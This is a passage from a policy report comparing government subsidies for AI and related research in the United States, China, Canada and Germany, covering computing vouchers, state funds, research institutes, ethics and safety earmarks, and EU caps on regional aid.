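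The safety purpose seems unfulfilled so far, though not because commercial work displaced it. Hochul's announcement connected public computing with AI safety, but no member's published rules reserve time for safety work, and researchers mostly used the machine for the science they already did. Reserving a fixed share of the hours for safety would make it much easier to check whether that purpose is being met. A 5 percent share, for example, would be 315,000 service units a year.

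### California's stem cell agency

California has a longer record with a program of this kind. In 2004 voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research through a new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, and the measure gave priority to work that federal agencies were unlikely to support. It was also meant to bring the state jobs, tax revenue, royalties and a world-leading biotech industry.

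In 2009 President Barack Obama lifted most of the restrictions, which removed much of the original reason for a state program. The agency continued, shifting from its heavy early spending on laboratory buildings, training and basic research toward clinical trials, often with companies. By 2020 it had supported more than 60 trials. That year voters approved another $5.5 billion under Proposition 14, which also widened the range of research the agency could fund.

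Industry also gained influence. Universities, companies and patient groups held seats on the board that approved grants, and in 2012 a review by the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, warned that this created conflicts of interest. That September the board approved a loan of about $20 million to StemCells Inc., although the agency's scientific reviewers had twice rejected the proposal. Robert Klein, the board's former chairman, had spoken in favor of it. In 2014 the agency's president joined the company's board a week after leaving the agency. The company closed two years later without a treatment on the market. After the 2012 review, the agency changed its rules so that board members from institutions that could receive grants no longer voted on them.

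The agency also used familiar measures of success. In a 2019 study it commissioned, economists at the University of Southern California credited it with $10.7 billion of economic output and more than 56,000 jobs in the state. The royalties voters had heard about were slower to arrive, and the first payment, in 2018, was about $190,000.

Whether this counts as mission drift depends on which promise one starts from. Voters wanted cures, and successful laboratory research eventually has to move to clinical trials and companies. But the program was also meant to fund what federal agencies wouldn't, and it drifted from that aim by continuing to grow after the gap had narrowed. Public computing programs could drift in the same way. If computing becomes cheap enough for universities to buy their own, Empire AI will need a new purpose, because it will still have a building, a staff and members who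 want it to continue.

### When commercial use is the public benefit

A program's shift toward commercial aims might be how the public benefits from it. Grant's team in Buffalo is using Alpha to predict how proteins change shape, which could shorten the search for new drugs. A university can't manufacture a drug or pay for a large clinical trial, so patients will benefit only if a company takes up the work. On this view, patents and follow-on funding are early signs that research is reaching the people who paid for it, and the results of a program that avoided companies would go no further than journals.

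That is a good argument for letting companies use the results, but a weaker one for letting them use the computers. Any number of companies can use a published finding at once, but researchers can't use a chip while a company is using it, and by early 2025 Alpha was running at full capacity. Companies can also usually pay for their own computing, and Nagar and Eaves point out that American startups have plenty of private financing. Giving computing time to a startup that would have rented it anyway is a windfall, like a grant to a company that had its own research money.

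Public computing programs can compromise between commercial and public aims. Europe's shared supercomputing program lets companies apply for time if they publish what they find, according to Nagar and Eaves. A state could also sell idle hours at the full market price and spend the income on more time for researchers.

The reply also holds only if a company wants the result. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a gene therapy for children born with a rare and often fatal immune disorder, partly with the stem cell agency's money. In results published in 2021, it had worked in 48 of 50 children. Orchard Therapeutics, which held the license, had stopped investing in it because so few patients needed it, and families waited while the university worked to get the rights back.

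Much AI safety research has a similar weakness, because a developer gains little by paying for a test that might delay its own product. A state can respond by reserving public computing for safety research, as California's agency proposes. It can also create customers for safety work, as SB 813 might if developers had reason to pay the certified testers. Public computing would then matter most for safety questions that developers don't want to investigate.

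## Provinces and cities outside the United States

The largest American subsidy for AI hardly exists abroad, because most countries don't tax servers the way US states do. Germany, China, Ontario and Quebec use value-added taxes, a system Walczak recommends. A company there pays tax when it buys a server, then deducts it from the tax it owes on its own sales, so only the final customer bears the cost. A data center in Frankfurt therefore gets roughly the same tax relief under ordinary law that Virginia offers as an incentive, and it doesn't have to promise any jobs. The comparison suggests that the billions Texas and Virginia give up depend partly on how US states tax servers.

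Regions in these countries still use cheap electricity, investment funds and research institutes to compete for AI. Some face limits from a higher government that no US state faces.

### Vouchers and cheap electricity in China

Chinese cities and provinces subsidize the users of AI computers as well as the owners. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), an article from the American foreign policy think tank FPRI, describes computing vouchers that startups in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen can spend on time in data centers. A voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000. At the rent of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $200,000 pays for an eight-chip server for most of a year. Zhejiang, the home province of the AI developer DeepSeek, has offered up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

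In July 2026 Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, extended the idea to ready-made AI models. Companies that buy access through its platform get subsidies of up to 65 percent on top of a bulk discount, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). Only companies operating in the zone qualify, which also gives companies a reason to register there.

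Other local governments cut data centers' power bills. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports cuts of up to half for some of the largest data centers if they use Chinese chips. Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips that September, and Chinese chips need more power. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia as provinces that offer the discount, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as beneficiaries. At half price, a data center's bill stays the same even if its chips use twice as much electricity for the same work. The provinces are both attracting data centers and paying for a national goal, the use of Chinese chips. American exemptions, by contrast, apply to servers regardless of who made their chips.

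### Idle data centers and Beijing's rules

Vouchers probably add more computing in China than they would in the United States, because some Chinese data centers have had idle machines. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports that some ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity after a building boom. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Running an idle chip costs little more than the electricity, whereas subsidizing scarce chips mostly raises their price. Demand has grown since those reports, so less capacity may be idle now.

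But the machines are idle partly because local governments are all trying to build the same industry. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

The central government restricts this kind of competition. Since August 2024, regulations on fair competition have barred local governments from giving particular companies tax breaks or subsidies unless national law or the State Council, China's cabinet, allows it. In January 2025 the State Council also told local governments not to set up investment funds to lure companies.

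Both rules leave a lot of room for local subsidies. Policies that promote scientific and technological progress can qualify for an exception, which could cover much of AI, and the agency that drafts a policy usually reviews it for compliance. The electricity discounts and E-Town's vouchers both appeared after the 2024 regulations took effect, so the rules evidently haven't stopped local AI subsidies, though the subsidies might have been larger without them.

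### Chinese governments as venture capitalists

China's local governments also buy shares in AI companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces government funds' investments by linking investment databases to China's company registry. Because 82 percent of the funds' transactions went into other funds, the paper follows the money through up to four layers of ownership, which ties more than 90 percent of it to actual businesses. The data cover 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital. Between 2000 and 2023 these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies.

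The definition of an AI company is loose. It includes any company whose registered line of business mentions a term such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", and 1.4 million companies meet it.

China's private funds are concentrated on the richer coast, and many poorer provinces have almost none. Its government funds are spread roughly in proportion to AI companies, with poorer provinces having somewhat more than their share. Beraja and colleagues point out that China restricts where people can move, so a founder inland can't always go to where the investors are. A local fund could therefore add a company to the national total. An American founder can move to San Francisco, so a state fund is more likely to change only the company's location.

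Before the investment, the companies that private funds chose had produced about three times as much software as those that government funds chose. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had grown by about 500 percent, a higher rate than the privately backed companies, but they had started from a smaller base. For example, a company that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 percent but adds 24 programs instead of 10. The privately backed companies stayed ahead in total output.

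Of the 4,115 AI companies in China that received both government and private investment, about 71 percent got the government's first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought a stake directly than when it had invested through another fund, especially if the company had little software to show. Beraja and colleagues interpret a direct stake as a signal that the company suits coming government policy. Howell's American evidence differs, since grants there worked by paying for prototypes and not by impressing investors. Official approval probably matters more in China, where a company's prospects depend more on the government. Beraja and colleagues concede that government connections, and perhaps corruption, may also explain why private money follows.

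These findings don't show what share of the investment would not have happened without government money. Government funds may just invest earlier than private ones, and some of their companies would have found money elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost, and warn against applying their findings to countries without China's restrictions.

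Other research is less favorable. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) finds that backing from a wholly government-owned fund manager seems to reduce a venture's chance of success, though such managers may have aims other than profit. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese fund managers to rate investor profiles with randomly varied characteristics. The average manager disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. If good companies feel the same way, that would help explain why government funds end up with weaker ones.

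### Canada's three institutes

Canada's provinces share the cost of their main AI programs with the federal government, which has funded three institutes since 2017: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The federal government committed C$125 million to its first AI strategy and C$443.8 million to the second, which runs to 2031 and also pays for other programs. *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), by the federal innovation department (ISED), found that about half of each institute's revenue came from other sources, including provinces and companies.

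| Institute | Province | Recent provincial support | Share of revenue from non-federal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amii | Alberta | C$50 million over five years (announced 2026) | 47 percent |
| Mila | Quebec | C$36 million (announced 2026) | 53 percent |
| Vector | Ontario | C$8.1 million (fiscal 2024–25) | 52 percent |

All three provinces want commercial results. Alberta is drawing its C$50 million from five ministries, including those for health care, education and social services, according to BetaKit's *Alberta to invest $50 million into Amii over five years*. The Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* says intellectual property created with provincial money should be owned and commercialized in Alberta. That protects the province's return but could limit spillovers to other places, which make research grants worthwhile nationally.

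The Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials* show that it spent C$15.5 million on helping companies and hospitals use AI, and C$12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships. Mila has renewed its focus on commercialization under its current scientific director and is raising a US$100 million venture fund with the investment firm Inovia, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research*.

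### Did the researchers stay, and did companies gain?

Unlike American state audits, Canada's evaluation covered whether people would have left the country. ISED surveyed holders of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts that the federal strategy pays for. Sixty-one percent had considered a job abroad, and another 10 percent had considered only a job elsewhere in Canada. If those answers are a good guide, the chairs mostly keep researchers in the country and don't just move them between provinces. However, considering a job is much weaker evidence than having an offer, and the respondents had an interest in the program continuing.

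ISED cites the Paulson Institute's estimate that Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10 percent in 2019 to 3 percent in 2022. Canada kept adding researchers, but other countries added them faster. The share might have fallen further without the chairs, but nobody has estimated by how much.

*U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (Vernon, 2026) reports that Amii gave the University of Alberta C$30 million to hire 25 researchers, or C$1.2 million per researcher. Canada gained the researchers who came from abroad, but any who came from Toronto or Montreal only moved between provinces.

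Ontario's figures have the same gap. The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* says that 91 percent of employed graduates from the master's programs the institute recognizes stayed in Ontario, but doesn't compare them with other graduates of the same universities. It also counts 38 AI companies that moved to the province, but not those that left.

According to The Logic, the institutes' own figures show that 1,856 companies took part in their commercial programs and contributed C$37 million, about C$20,000 each, and that three-quarters saw gains such as higher productivity or lower costs. ISED's survey of the institutes' partners found more modest results.

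| Result reported by the institutes' partners | Share |
|---|---|
| Developed at least one new AI product or process | 53 percent |
| Reduced manual work | 37 percent |
| Reduced costs | 14 percent |
| Increased revenue | 12 percent |
| Increased profit | 4 percent |

The federal strategy also subsidizes company projects through industry clusters. About 38 percent of the recipients said they would not have gone ahead without the money, and 6 percent said they would have moved a facility to another country. Most of the others said they would have done less or started later. The 38 percent is self-reported and slightly higher than Georgia's estimate of the same share for data centers. The projects were expected to create 562 jobs by 2025–26. ISED's survey implied they had created 162 so far, and the evaluators attributed the gap to delays.

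A subsidized company can also leave by being sold. Quebec's public pension fund manager set up a C$250 million AI fund in 2019. The fund supported Element AI, a Montreal company that the American firm ServiceNow later bought.

### Obvia: a budget line for ethics

Unlike most places in this comparison, Quebec has funded a body whose only job is to study AI's effects on society. Obvia, an observatory based on a network of universities, opened with C$1.5 million a year for five years from Quebec's research fund and economy ministry, according to Ville de Montréal, the city government. A second grant doubled the total to C$15 million for 2023–2028. Université Laval's *L'OBVIA reçoit une subvention de 15M$ des Fonds de recherche du Québec* (2023) says this grant pays for interdisciplinary research teams, young researchers, public education and debate.

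Obvia's first grant, C$7.5 million, counts as earmarked under the rule used for the American budgets because it is reserved for work on ethics and social effects. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Investissements publics favorisant le développement et le déploiement responsables de l'IA* (2023) lists about C$800 million of the province's AI spending, and the grant is just under 1 percent of that total. The largest item, C$402 million, included computing infrastructure and other supporting technology. Without it, Obvia's share is about 2 percent.

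The second grant is still small compared with Quebec's industrial spending. In March 2026 the province gave more than C$141 million to Luqia, a laboratory that helps companies innovate and whose work extends beyond AI (Luqia, 2026). Obvia has more than 290 researchers (Saba and Langlois, 2025, *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*), so C$3 million a year comes to about C$10,000 each. That can pay for projects and events, but the researchers' salaries must come from their universities.

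The rest of Quebec's AI money carries few ethical conditions. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec found that responsible AI was not a criterion when the province invested in private companies, and that companies funded by the economy ministry didn't have to report on whether they followed ethical AI principles. It also found the effects of the spending hard to assess, because funded organizations mostly count activities, such as the number of projects they supported. A small grant to an observatory lets a government say that it pays for ethics without changing most of its AI spending. Obvia's research may still influence policy, but no evaluation appears to have tested whether it has.

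Most Canadian money for testing dangerous AI is federal. Ottawa's June 2026 AI strategy totals C$2.3 billion, including C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$130 million for commercializing AI research (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). The safety institute's share is about 2 percent, similar to Obvia's.

### Two German states

Baden-Württemberg launched Cyber Valley in 2016 with the Max Planck Society, the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart, and companies such as Bosch, BMW and Daimler. Amazon joined the next year. Like the better cluster programs, it builds on existing strengths, paying for research groups and professorships in a region that already had a Max Planck institute for intelligent systems. It also connects public research with large companies that could pay for a lot of research themselves, as Bavaria's earlier High-Tech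 Offensive did.

In late 2018 students in Tübingen occupied a lecture hall to protest against Amazon's role in Cyber Valley and the possibility of military research. Cyber Valley then set up a public advisory board to consider the ethical and social consequences of projects that apply to Cyber Valley's research fund. The board provides some ethical review but, unlike Obvia, has no money reserved for studying AI's effects, so this report counts Cyber Valley only as *possible* safety funding.

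North Rhine-Westphalia has funded work closer to safety engineering through its "Certified AI" project, which develops ways to test whether an AI system should be certified. The Fraunhofer research institute IAIS leads the project with Germany's federal cybersecurity office. In 2021 Fraunhofer IAIS published a catalog of tests in six areas: fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. An inspector would use it to set measurable targets for a particular system, such as a maximum error rate for each group of users, and then check the evidence that the system meets them.

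This money was clearly earmarked for safety, and any inspector outside the state can use the results. The work differs from testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, because the catalog suits systems with a defined job, such as sorting loan applications. No published study appears to compare either German program with similar regions that lacked one.

### How the European Union caps regional subsidies

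German states can't bid for companies as freely as American ones. The EU's treaties ban public aid that favors particular companies and distorts trade between member countries, whether a national government, a state or a town pays it. There are exceptions, but for large awards the government must get the European Commission's approval first. If it pays without permission, the Commission can order the company to return the money.

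Regional aid for new factories and similar investments is one exception. The Commission approves a map of poorer areas for each country and caps aid in each area at a percentage of the project's cost. Rich regions, including most of Baden-Württemberg, can't give large companies this kind of aid. The cap is lower for very large projects. In 2018 the Commission let Slovakia give Jaguar Land Rover €125 million toward a €1.4 billion car plant. The area's cap was 25 percent, but the rules at the time counted only half of the costs between €50 million and €100 million and about a third of anything above that, so the limit for the plant was about 9 percent. By comparison, Volkswagen's package in Tennessee, some of it spread over decades, was worth more than half of the plant's initial cost of about $1 billion.

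For large projects, the Commission also asks what would have happened without the aid. Germany wanted to give BMW about €45 million to build electric cars in Leipzig, in the state of Saxony. BMW's planning documents showed that Leipzig would cost €17 million more than Munich, so in 2014 the Commission allowed only €17 million. The EU's courts upheld the decision.

The BMW rule would change who gains in the earlier auction. In that auction, state A values a company's project at $100 million, and the company would earn $20 million more there than in state B. Suppose A is now a rich region that can't offer aid, and B can pay only the cost difference.

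| Outcome | Open bidding | EU-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| B values the project at $130 million | B wins, pays $120 million and gains $10 million | B wins, pays $20 million and gains $110 million |
| B values the project at $90 million | A keeps the project and pays $70 million | B wins, pays $20 million and gains $70 million, but A loses $100 million |

In the first row the project goes to the same place with or without the cap, and the region keeps $100 million that would otherwise have gone to the company. In the second row the cap stops A from offering enough to keep the project, so it leaves, and A, B and the company are together $30 million worse off than if it had stayed. A cap therefore saves public money most reliably when the poorer region gains more from the project.

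Research funding has looser limits. Governments can generally cover half of a large company's industrial research costs and a quarter of its development costs, with more for small companies and joint projects. Money for universities' own research usually doesn't count as aid, which may be part of why Baden-Württemberg supports AI mainly through universities and institutes. The Commission also lets public funding for a shared laboratory stay outside the aid rules if companies pay to use no more than 20 percent of its yearly capacity. A European version of Empire AI that moved toward commercial work would therefore face an outside check, which no US program has.

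### Do the caps work?

In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Chiara Criscuolo, Ralf Martin and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of EU rule changes that raised or lowered the maximum subsidy in different parts of Britain. Raising an area's maximum by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing jobs there by about 10 percent. All of the increase came from small companies, while large ones took the money without expanding.

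In *Spillover, Efficiency, and Equity Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies*, Sebastian Siegloch, Nils Wehrhöfer and Tobias Etzel found an effect of similar size in East Germany, where cutting the subsidy rate by one percentage point lowered manufacturing employment by about 1 percent.

The ceilings clearly matter, since changing them would not affect companies' behavior if governments were already paying less than the maximum. The British result also suggests that the EU is right to be strictest with large companies, where lowering the subsidy eliminates few jobs. Neither study directly measures bidding between regions. Kenneth Thomas, a political scientist who has compared incentives in Europe and the United States, credits the EU's rules with restraining subsidies in Europe while American subsidies kept growing. That is plausible, but Europe and the United States also differ in taxes, land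 use and the power of local officials.

The caps don't stop German towns from competing on business tax, because each town sets its own rate and a low rate for everyone doesn't favor particular companies. In 2012 Monheim, a town in North Rhine-Westphalia, cut its rate by about a third and attracted many companies. Its neighbor Leverkusen nearly halved its rate in 2020.

Since 2023 the Commission has also sometimes let governments exceed the caps to match offers from outside Europe for clean technology factories. In January 2024 it approved €902 million for the Swedish battery maker Northvolt to build a factory in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, on the grounds that the company would otherwise go to the United States. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden 14 months later. A government that wanted to match American subsidies for AI data centers would probably make the same argument.

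### The countries compared

| Country | Who restrains bidding | Earmarked safety or ethics money | What evaluators have studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The central government, with broad exceptions | None in the vouchers, power discounts or funds described here | Government funds' investments, without a but-for share |
| Canada | The provinces, by agreement | Obvia in Quebec, and the federal AI Safety Institute | Researchers' and companies' own accounts of the federal strategy |
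| Germany | The European Commission and the EU's courts | North Rhine-Westphalia's certification project | Regional investment aid and older cluster programs, but apparently not the AI programs |
| United States | Nobody, apart from local truces such as the one between Kansas and Missouri | None in the data center exemptions | Effects within a state, rarely on other states |

In 1995, Canada's provinces agreed not to pay companies to move existing operations from one province to another. A later trade agreement kept that promise, but provinces can still compete for new laboratories and researchers. In 2006, the US Supreme Court had a chance to consider limiting state subsidies when taxpayers challenged Ohio's tax credit for a Jeep plant. It dismissed the case because the taxpayers had no right to sue, and didn't decide whether such credits are legal.

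Some American findings therefore depend on American institutions. Data center exemptions cost so much because states tax business equipment, and companies can capture most of the gain from bidding because no authority limits the offers. The case for local investment funds is probably stronger in China than in Ohio, because Chinese founders find it harder to move.

AI subsidies seem to include little money for safety whatever a country's institutions. Quebec chose to fund ethics research but gave it 1 or 2 percent of its AI budget, even though the province had no sales tax exemption to defend and shared its costs with the federal government. North Rhine-Westphalia's certification project seems more promising, because companies that need a certificate have a reason to pay for the tests once the public money runs out.
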